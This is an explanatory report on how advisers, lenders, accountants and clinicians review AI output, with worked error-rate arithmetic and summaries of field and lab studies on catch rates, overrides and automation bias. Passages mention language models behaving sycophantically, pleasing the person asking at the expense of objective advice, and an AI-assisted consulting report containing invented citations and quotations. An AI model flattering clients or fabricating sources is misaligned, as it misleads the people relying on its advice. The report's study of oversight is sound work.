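# Human oversight of AI output in advisory professions: effects on quality and speed of adoption

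## What does it mean for an adviser to oversee an AI's output?

Human oversight of AI in the advisory professions means that a person monitors what an AI system produces for a client and can step in when the output is wrong. An adviser is a person who recommends a course of action to a client and is responsible for that recommendation, such as a financial planner, an insurance broker, an accountant or a lawyer. Many advisers now start a case from a summary, calculation or draft letter produced by software, rather than from their own notes. The software is often a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text). In adviser review, the adviser checks the output and can change or reject it before the client relies on it. Advice that has been through this check is reviewed AI advice, and advice that reaches the client without a person checking it is AI-only advice.

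Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who work in computer science, psychology and law, define oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene when its output creates a risk. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone does not count. The overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise an error and enough authority to correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue that giving someone responsibility without authority creates an illusion of control.

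### The steps of an advice case

A couple in their thirties, with two small children and a mortgage, might ask a broker which life insurance to buy. The broker's work roughly follows the steps that CFP Board's *Financial Planning and Application of the Practice Standards* (2020) sets out for American financial planners: learn the client's circumstances and goals, analyse the alternatives, develop a recommendation, present it, carry it out, and monitor it. That standard covers general planning, and an insurance case is shorter, but the same order applies.

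The broker first gathers facts about the clients' incomes, debts, ages, health and existing cover. The board's *Practice Standards Reference Guide* asks for qualitative as well as quantitative information, and tells planners to confirm it with the client. Software is already common at this step. Vendors such as Aveni (*9 AI Automations for FCA Suitability Reports in 2026*) advertise tools that capture the opening interview, fill in the client's record and draft the suitability report, in which a British adviser explains why a recommendation fits the client.

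Next, the broker researches the options by comparing policies and prices. Kiplinger's *AI Can Help Your Financial Adviser Deliver More Thoughtful Planning* reports that summarising documents and extracting information are the leading uses of generative AI among the member firms of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerages. The broker then decides what kind of policy to recommend, for how much and for how many years, writes down the reasons, and delivers the advice in a meeting or by email. He should review the case a year or two later, because the client's family may have changed. Software can propose the policy, draft the reasons and the email, and flag clients whose circumstances seem to have changed.

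Firms are slower to use AI in the recommendation itself. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, surveyed over 4,100 advice firms in 2025 for its *Understanding financial advice market*. Among small firms (one to five advisers), 14% said they would use AI in their advice processes, against 38% of medium-sized firms and 52% of large ones. In the United States, IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* cites a 2026 study by the brokerage Charles Schwab in which 63% of independent advisers had adopted AI in some form, mostly for notes and emails. Wealth managers, who run clients' portfolios, look more cautious still. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA wealth management survey report* (2026), 13% of about 400 British firms use AI tools.

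Even clerical use of AI can affect the advice, because later work relies on the notes. Suppose the mother mentions in the first meeting that she will leave her job in the spring to work for herself. Her employer would pay the family £160,000 if she died while employed there, but the software's meeting note omits her plan to leave. The software then calculates that the family would need £500,000 if she died, subtracts the £160,000, and recommends a policy for £340,000. The arithmetic is right and the letter reads well, but from the spring onwards the family's cover is £160,000 too low, and nobody could discover this from the letter alone.

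### How much a person sees

The forms of oversight differ first of all in how much of the output passes under someone's eyes.

At one end, the broker must approve and sign every output before it reaches a client. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this approval to a gate, because the process yields no result without the person's act. A broker who reads only the letter will sign it, but one who also checks the meeting recording will find the remark about the new job and raise the sum to £500,000. Replacing the software's recommendation in this way is an override.

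Under selective review, a rule decides which cases a person checks. The rule might pick cases in which the software reports low confidence, or those that involve a serious illness or a large sum. The couple are young and healthy, so their case looks ordinary. If the firm sends every policy above £400,000 to a broker, the correct figure would have triggered a review, but the mistaken one is below the threshold. The error therefore keeps the case from reaching the broker who might have caught it.

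Under live supervision, the software conducts the conversation with the family, perhaps by chat, while the broker follows it on a screen and can take over. Baum and Laux call this a switch, since the process runs to its end unless someone intervenes. The broker would see the mother's remark as she typed it. But if he goes to lunch, the conversation continues and the family could buy the wrong policy, whereas at an approval gate they would have to wait for him. He will also miss much of what is said if he is following eight conversations at once.

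A firm can also check a sample of files afterwards. British advice firms told the FCA that they review around 30% of files for initial and replacement advice and around 20% for ongoing advice, and some review none for certain types of advice. These figures cover advice in general, most of it presumably given without AI, so they are better evidence of what firms find practicable than of how they supervise software. If a firm reviews a random 30% of files, the couple's file has a 30% chance of being checked, and only after they have bought the policy. The family can still buy a second policy for the missing £160,000 if the mother's health has not changed, so for life insurance Baum and Laux are slightly too strict in holding that delayed review can change only future decisions.

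Gaube and colleagues use the term systemic oversight for monitoring aggregate results instead of individual files. A manager might track the average sum insured, the number of complaints, or how often brokers override the software. If the software overlooks one client's remark, the average barely changes. But if it regularly leaves out planned job changes, the manager may notice that clients who became self-employed tend to be underinsured, a pattern that a broker reading one file at a time could easily miss. Gaube and colleagues expect this kind of oversight to lead to the system being redesigned or retrained.

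In the last case, the couple put their question to a general-purpose chatbot and buy what it suggests, with no adviser reviewing the answer. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* reports that the Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance, found that people who use such tools are unaware they have no redress if the answer is bad.

Another kind of control falls outside this scale because the person exercises it before there is any output. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company, about how they oversee AI programs that write code. Besides watching the work and reviewing it afterwards, the developers set limits before starting and planned the task with the program. So small a group in another trade can't show how often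 brokers do this, but the practice transfers easily. For example, an insurance firm could prevent its software from calculating any sum until the client has answered a question about expected job changes.

Firms mix these forms with good reason, because a broker who uses the software to prepare his own case and then approves the result is checking work that is partly his. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that running a process makes it harder to keep the distance needed to criticise it, and they suggest placing an independent checker at another level. For the couple, the checker might be a colleague who samples files and has never met them.

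### Nominal review, and why "human in the loop" conceals it

In nominal review, a person signs off on output without examining it closely enough to find an error. For example, a broker with forty letters to sign by five o'clock may open each one and click "approve". According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), such routine approval "supplies no oversight at all". Any of the forms of oversight above can become nominal. The colleague who samples files may tick the boxes without reading, and the manager may never act on the figures.

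Records seldom show whether a broker reviewed a letter properly. A broker who read the letter and the meeting notes carefully and found nothing to change leaves the same log entry as one who read neither. Baum and Laux distinguish the two, in principle, by whether the broker would have stopped a defective letter. Because this is a claim about what would have happened, a firm can test it only by looking at cases where the software was wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer notices and corrects.

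The usual phrase for oversight, "human in the loop", does little to define it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises an action, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback from which the system learns. The related phrase "human on the loop" is also used inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses it for the supervision of low-risk systems, while Baum and Laux argue that European law requires a human on the loop for high-risk ones.

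A vendor can therefore truthfully promise an insurer that a human is in the loop on every policy, whether the policy went through the broker who checked the recording or the one who clicked forty times. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It proposes asking instead who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention changes anything. In the trade press, Schwab (2026) also calls the phrase an "increasingly vague catchphrase" in *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*.

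Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) summarises the five human roles named in the Mills Review, in order of growing autonomy for the AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These roles describe who leads the work but not how closely the human checks it, so an "approver" may read all of the AI's output or none of it.

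### What the check is for

People want three things from oversight. The most obvious is to find errors, such as the missing £160,000.

They also want someone who answers for the advice. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, grants that AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers. But in remarks reported by IBTimes UK, he argued that it has no fiduciary duty (the legal obligation to put the client's interests first) and cannot suffer for a mistake. Not every human adviser has a fiduciary duty either, as the same article notes, but a client can at least complain about a person or a firm, or sue them. Fidelity's *AI in financial advice and FCA expectations* says that British advisers and their firms remain liable when they use AI. Answering for advice includes explaining it. The couple should be able to ask why £340,000 and hear about the alternatives, and a broker who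 can only reply that the software suggested it has not explained the advice.

The remaining purpose of oversight is to comply with laws that require a person to take part in a decision or to oversee the system that makes it.

One form of oversight can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The broker who clicked forty times gives the couple someone to hold responsible, but leaves them underinsured. His signature might satisfy a law that requires only that a person take part, but not one that requires effective oversight. The manager watching aggregate figures may correct the software for thousands of later clients without being able to explain anything to this family. A second program that compares every letter with the meeting recording might well catch the omission more reliably than a tired broker, but it can't be held responsible. Requiring the broker's signature can also be unfair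 to him, because if he has ninety seconds for each letter, he takes the blame for errors he had no real chance of finding.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even a broker with the time and authority to check an AI's work can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about AI agents, connect it with anchoring, the pull of an answer that a person sees before forming one of their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another tire and stop looking closely. The broker sees the figure of £340,000 in a finished letter, after hundreds of letters that were fine. Listening to the recording would take him half an hour, and on most days he would find nothing wrong. Automation bias can therefore grow out of good experience with a system that is usually right,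 and not only out of laziness or ignorance.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is as good as a person's or better. A broker who once saw the software make a silly mistake may redo every later calculation by hand and occasionally replace a correct figure with a wrong one. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer changes to incorrect ones. Clients can have the aversion too. The couple might ignore a sound recommendation after learning that software produced it, and stay uninsured.

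Review is harder to improve because reducing one of these tendencies can increase the other. If a firm teaches its brokers to distrust the software, they may catch more omissions like the mother's new job but also change more good recommendations for the worse, so the firm has to count both.

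## Does an adviser's review make the advice better?

Review improves advice only if the reviewer repairs more wrong recommendations than he spoils right ones. Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate d and the wrong-override rate f. The errors that the reviewer misses make up e(1 − d) of all cases, and the errors that he introduces make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

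This is lower than e only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a broker reviews 1,000 letters written by his firm's software, which gets 10% of them wrong. He corrects 60% of the 100 wrong letters (d = 0.6) and introduces errors into 5% of the 900 correct ones (f = 0.05). His clients receive 85 wrong letters instead of 100, because he misses 40 and spoils 45.

The firm then buys better software, which errs in only 4% of cases. The broker corrects 24 of the 40 wrong letters and misses 16, but he also introduces errors into 48 of the 960 correct ones. His clients receive 64 wrong letters, compared with 40 from the software alone.

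| AI error rate | Letters repaired, per 1,000 | Letters spoiled, per 1,000 | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 8.5% |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 7.7% |
| 4% | 24 | 48 | 6.4% |
| 1% | 6 | 50 | 5.4% |

The break-even error rate for the software is e = f/(d + f), or about 7.7% for this broker. If the software makes mistakes less often than that, his review makes the advice worse. However good the software becomes, his clients will still get wrong advice in about 5% of cases, because that is how often he spoils a good letter. A reviewer who improved a weak model's work can therefore damage a stronger model's work without changing his habits. A firm that measured the benefit of review two years ago, with an older model, can't assume that it still exists.

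For review to make the advice better, more than half of the overrides that change whether the advice is right must correct wrong advice. The broker met this condition with the older software, where 60 of 105 such overrides were corrections, but not with the newer software, where only 24 of 72 were.

The formula treats d and f as fixed, although reviewers adapt to the software. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with 181 recruiters, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort as the AI gets better, which would lower the catch rate. An inattentive reviewer probably changes fewer correct letters too. In nominal review, where the reviewer changes nothing, the error rate is e.

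The formula also weights all errors equally. A family that is £160,000 short of cover could lose its home, whereas a family with £50,000 too much pays a somewhat higher premium. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a spoiled letter, the broker's review is still worthwhile at an AI error rate of 4%, even though it spoils 48 letters and repairs only 24. A reviewer whose mistakes are mostly overcautious can therefore make the advice wrong more often and still reduce the harm.

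### What pooled experiments found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people did a task with an AI's help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises its results in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). We would expect the last result from the error-rate condition, since a strong AI leaves a person few errors to catch and many correct answers to spoil.

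*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from a judgment task in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. A firm that only compared its advisers with and without the software would see a gain of 14 percentage points, but not that the AI alone was four points more accurate than advisers using it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses in the 2024 meta-analysis came from decision tasks, while teams that created content gained. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Advisory work includes both kinds of task, because choosing £340,000 of cover is a decision and drafting the letter that explains it is closer to creating content.

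Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, since few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one firm.

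AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check rather than a reliability study. Its results agree with the 2024 results, which people compiled by hand, and this makes a large error less likely.

Neither meta-analysis is mainly about adviser review. In most of the experiments, a person worked on the task with the AI rather than checking a finished recommendation for a client. The meta-analyses also compare the combination with the better of the AI and the person, which is a stricter test than a firm needs. A firm choosing between reviewed and AI-only advice needs to know only whether review beats the AI. The two tests are the same only where the AI is better than the person, which is increasingly the normal case for calculations and product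 comparisons but less clearly so for judging what a client really wants.

Vaccaro and colleagues also report, as a secondary finding, that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. For example, a broker might ask the family about their plans and let the software calculate the sum. This finding may be more useful to a firm than the averages. It is a correlation across experiments that differ in many other respects, so it gives firms a reason to try the arrangement but doesn't prove that it works.

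### Bankers and a default model

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested adviser review of investment advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering a new product that would let customers invest in other people's personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform to predict whether a borrower would default, based on seven facts such as the borrower's income and the size and purpose of the loan. It was right for 73% of loans not used in training.

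In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans drawn from a set of 24. For each loan, the banker rated the risk on a seven-step scale and said whether a typical customer should invest. The banker then saw the AI's risk rating and judged the loan again. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. They also picked two of each banker's twenty judgments and paid ten euros for each correct recommendation among them.

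The bankers moved towards the AI's rating after seeing it, and their final recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone (p = 0.23). According to the paper's abstract, giving a banker the final say "does not compromise the quality of the advice".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A p-value of 0.23 means that, if review made no difference, a gap of at least this size would occur by chance in about 23 of every 100 such samples. That is too often to conclude that review did harm, but it does not show that review was harmless. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better. A firm would want to know if its reviewers were making the advice 8 points worse, and a sample of 27 bankers with ten loans each was too small to rule this out. With only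 24 loans in the set, a different selection might also have changed the result. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, and say that accuracy was not their main interest because it depends on the model and on the loans they chose.

These averages give rough estimates of the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. The only options were to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed in 30 of every 100 judgments, and the bankers made 3 fewer correct judgments per 100 than the AI. So the bankers corrected the AI in about 13 or 14 of those disagreements and wrongly overrode it in 16 or 17. If the AI erred on these loans about as often as in testing, the bankers caught around half of its errors and overrode more than a fifth of its correct answers.

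With rates like these, review helps only if the AI is wrong in at least about three cases out of ten, which is close to this one's error rate. If a model were wrong only 10% of the time, the same rates would leave about a quarter of the advice wrong after review. Bankers would presumably disagree less often with a model that good, so this figure illustrates the risk but isn't a forecast.

These results may not fully carry over to the broker and his letter. In some ways the bankers had a harder task, because a sensible recommendation to invest can still turn out wrong if the borrower falls ill, and no reviewer can catch that kind of error. A reviewer can catch the omission of the mother's new job by checking the meeting recording. The bankers also saw the same seven facts as the AI and never met a borrower, so they could not add the kind of knowledge that an adviser gets from talking to a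 client. They spent about ten minutes on the whole exercise.

In another way the bankers' task was easier, because they formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's rating, whereas a broker usually starts from the finished letter. The AI was also a 2021 model that predicted loan defaults, which is very different from a language model that drafts advice in fluent prose.

In the next stage, the researchers gave customers advice on ten of the loans, using the recommendation the bankers had made most often for each. The bankers' advice and the AI's were each right on seven loans. They differed on two, so the review had corrected one of the AI's recommendations and introduced an error in another. Customers still followed the reviewed advice more readily, so their willingness to follow advice doesn't measure its quality.

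### Overrides in lending

Lending provides the best evidence on overrides, because lenders have used statistical models for longer than advice firms have used language models, and they learn within a few years whether a loan was a good decision. It is also the nearest substitute for evidence on insurance underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and at what price. Studies that follow underwriters' overrides through to claims appear to be scarce, and a life insurance claim may come decades after the decision.

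Models often do this work better than people. In a randomised experiment in car lending (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025, *Rise of the Machines*), an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates, though the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Nobody reviewed the algorithm's decisions in this comparison, so it shows only that human underwriters would be reviewing a system that outperforms them.

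*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender where people do have the final say. The company let an AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered, so it hired loan officers to make the final decision. An officer receives the AI's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and can change the amount, the interest rate, the term, or the decision itself.

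The officers often departed from the AI's recommendations. For 61% of the loans that they approved in 2024, the AI had recommended a refusal. They also lent more money than the AI proposed, for longer and at lower rates. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, and the median difference was almost zero. But on average they did worse, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few of their decisions lost a great deal.

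The 0.5% figure is uncertain because nobody can observe how the loans would have turned out on the AI's terms. For loans the AI would have refused, Chen and colleagues used the terms it proposed in case the company lent anyway, although following the AI would have meant making no loan. The sample also leaves out applicants the officers turned away, including any the AI would have accepted. And the company brought in the officers to lend more, so profit per loan was not its only aim.

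The study mainly examines what made officers better or worse. Errors in the estimate matter less here, because they are unlikely to vary with, say, the time of day. Officers added more value when their written comments contained information the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with the interest payments. They did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, late on Fridays when weekly targets fell due, and when they had personal connections to the borrower. They also did worse when a case was complex, when the office was busy, and in the half hour before dinner, although the effect of tiredness was small.

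An insurance broker has much the same strengths and weaknesses. He hears things in conversation that the software has no record of, but he may also have a sales target that influences his advice.

Other lending studies are more favourable to review. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores and gave half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting the machine's score. The other half relied mainly on the score. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more, especially with private clients about whom little public information existed.

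The American platform LendingClub used to pick some borrowers at random for a human check after its algorithm had set an interest rate. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that checked borrowers paid higher rates. The increases predicted who would default better than the algorithm's rate did alone. Woo and colleagues interpret this as people reading the same information differently from the algorithm. They acknowledge that some increases were simple caution, which would have made some good borrowers pay too much.

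Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment with loan evaluators whose algorithm was already highly accurate, which by the arithmetic above leaves little room for review to help. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected specific mistakes, and that frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's main reasons did not override it much more often, but they chose their overrides better because they noticed when the reasons contradicted one another. This mostly reduced the number of good applicants the lender rejected by mistake. Lu was describing his own research and gave no effect sizes in the interview.

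*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, cites research in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A firm might therefore improve its average accuracy through review and still treat some clients unfairly.

The reviewers who helped usually had information that the model lacked, or intervened only for a specific reason. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in medicine in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions as they read scans did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* attributes the lack of improvement to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of their own. This suggests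 that access to the meeting recording may improve the broker's review more than a confidence score beside the £340,000. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because radiologists face a different task.

### Accountants

Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, describes a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting software. The software mainly classifies transactions, and an accountant checks the result.

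Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025) calculates that this cuts an average wait of 21.6 days by about a third. Accountants who used AI extensively also spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

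These figures are correlations. Accountants chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been quicker, or may have worked for better organised firms with tidier clients. Choi and Xie acknowledge this self-selection problem in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), their registration of a planned experiment.

The measure of quality is also indirect. Firms that used AI had 12% more separate accounts in their ledgers. For example, they might record bonuses and meals separately instead of under payroll. More detail helps someone reading the accounts, but detailed entries can still be wrong.

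The pilot experiment is better evidence of cause. Choi and Xie randomly assigned accountants to work with or without AI, and according to Sex, Drugs and Economics, those with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This shows that AI helps accountants, but not that accountants' review improves the AI's output, because the registered design has no group in which the AI works alone. Comparing only people with and without AI would also have made the judgment task in which people with AI scored 69% look like a success.

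The evidence on review itself comes from differences between senior and junior accountants. Murray reports that senior staff step in when the software's confidence drops, while juniors are more likely to accept its output even when it is flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions. Juniors may therefore miss more of the AI's errors and also reject more of its correct suggestions, although the study does not report either rate.

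The error-rate condition explains why the seniors' habit should work. The broker's better software gets 40 letters in every 1,000 wrong. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 as uncertain, and those 100 include half of the errors. If he reviews only the flagged letters, he corrects 12 of the 20 errors and spoils 4 of the 80 correct letters. His clients then receive 32 wrong letters, compared with 40 if he reviews nothing and 64 if he reviews everything. His skill is the same, but the letters he reviews have an error rate of 20% instead of 4%. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

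### The reviewer's own portfolio

Reviewers also bring their own preferences. Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy asked 190 professional financial advisers to read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and recommend one of seven portfolios for each, from very safe to very risky. They then gave language models the same task.

In the working paper *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) report that advisers tended to project their own investments onto their clients. When an adviser's own proportion of equities (company shares) was one standard deviation higher, the proportion held by the adviser's real clients was 0.3 standard deviations higher. The link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

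Part of the link between advisers' own holdings and their advice might not reflect bias, because advisers who take more risk may attract clients who do too. That can't explain the results for the fictional clients, since every adviser saw the same ten. The effect was narrower for these clients. Advisers with riskier portfolios of their own were more likely to recommend the portfolios with the most equities, but their own holdings made no such difference to the safer recommendations.

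The language models had a different bias. Most recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and paid less attention to differences between clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises the published version with nine models. It reports that £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 in 20 years on the most cautious model's recommendations, against £230,700 on the advisers' average recommendation, with little reduction in long-term risk. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the second figure to about £190,300, almost the same as the AI's result without a fee. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations.

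Baeckström and Matkovskyy propose that an AI should write the first draft and that a qualified adviser should be able to override it. Their study doesn't test this, because the advisers never saw an AI's draft. They answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, before any of these models existed. The study also has no correct portfolio for each client, so it can't show which overrides would correct mistakes.

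Whether an adviser's review improves the advice depends on how the adviser's bias combines with the model's. An adviser who holds a lot of equities might correct a model that is too cautious, and the average recommendation would look better. But he would be moving clients towards his own taste. A widow who needs her savings next year could end up with too much risk, while a young entrepreneur with a cautious adviser could stay in the model's overly cautious portfolio. A firm that checks only the average would miss both mistakes.

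Software can also pick up the adviser's bias before he reviews anything. When the researchers described the adviser and his portfolio to Google's Gemini, its recommendations showed strong projection too, and the projection disappeared when they left the description out. ChatGPT's recommendations showed almost none in either case. A firm that has its software learn each adviser's style could therefore build his preferences into the draft, and he would be unlikely to object to a recommendation he would have made himself.

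### Advice without a single right answer

The error-rate condition assumes that a recommendation is either right or wrong. But much of what advisers write has several qualities that can each be better or worse, and a review can improve one without changing another.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, studied everyday advice on self-discipline, using questions posted on Reddit. In their first experiment, people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared the most popular human replies with replies from language models, without knowing which was which, and preferred the models' replies. In the second, the researchers tried different ways of improving a draft, including having a language model find gaps in the draft and revise it, and having the model revise it under an expert's guidance.

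Raters reliably judged the advice better after the model revised it alone. The expert's guidance did not consistently make them like it more, but it did reduce sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the person who asks instead of giving objective advice. The expert-guided versions also added the fewest words and seemed the most human.

This is very different from regulated advice. The raters had not asked for the help themselves, nobody checked whether the advice worked, and the experts were not accountable for it. But sycophancy matters at least as much in financial advice. A client who is determined to retire at 55 may prefer a letter that makes the plan sound affordable. An adviser who adds that the money will run out at 78 has improved the advice, even if the client likes it less, and a firm that judged its reviewers by client satisfaction would miss the improvement.

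## Why do advisers miss AI errors, and what helps them catch more?

The broker's 60% catch rate was an assumption. In experiments, doctors and programmers, who do similar checking, often missed the AI's errors when the faulty work looked like good work. Most of them were competent and trying to get the answer right.

### How a competent reviewer misses an error

In his first week with new software, a broker listens to every meeting recording because he doesn't yet know what the software gets wrong. Each recording takes half an hour. If 4% of the software's letters contain an error, he listens for an average of twelve and a half hours per error. If a later version gets only 1% wrong, the average rises to fifty hours. Eventually he stops listening, and for weeks nothing bad happens.

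*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes are costly, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. So a firm that buys more accurate AI may have to spend more to get the same quality of review.

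Anchoring also affects his judgment. Having read £340,000 first, he asks whether that figure is reasonable instead of how much the family needs.

A polished letter also looks as if someone has checked it. Before language models, a well-organised letter with the right terms and footnotes usually meant that a colleague had spent an hour on it. Software produces the same polish in seconds, whether or not the content is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Nobody knows how much this adds to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

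Finally, the broker sees only what the software shows him. The mother's plan to leave her job is missing from the meeting note, the calculation and the letter, so the three documents agree. If he compares them carefully, he will become more confident in the wrong figure. More checking doesn't help unless he goes back to the recording or the client.

### Experiments on hidden errors

The clearest figures come from a radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

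| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, as it seems to among accountants, but even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. The study also did not use a real AI product, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than an advice firm would tolerate. If rarer errors are harder to notice, the study may understate the problem for brokers.

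Training people about AI does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The comparison group had error-free AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

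Reviewers may also not know that they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They either ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A firm therefore can't rely on advisers' own accounts of how well they review.

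### Failures on the record

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to the Australian government on the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The report cited nonexistent academic work and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that Deloitte later confirmed to the finance department that generative AI tools had caused errors in the citations. Deloitte repaid part of the fee.

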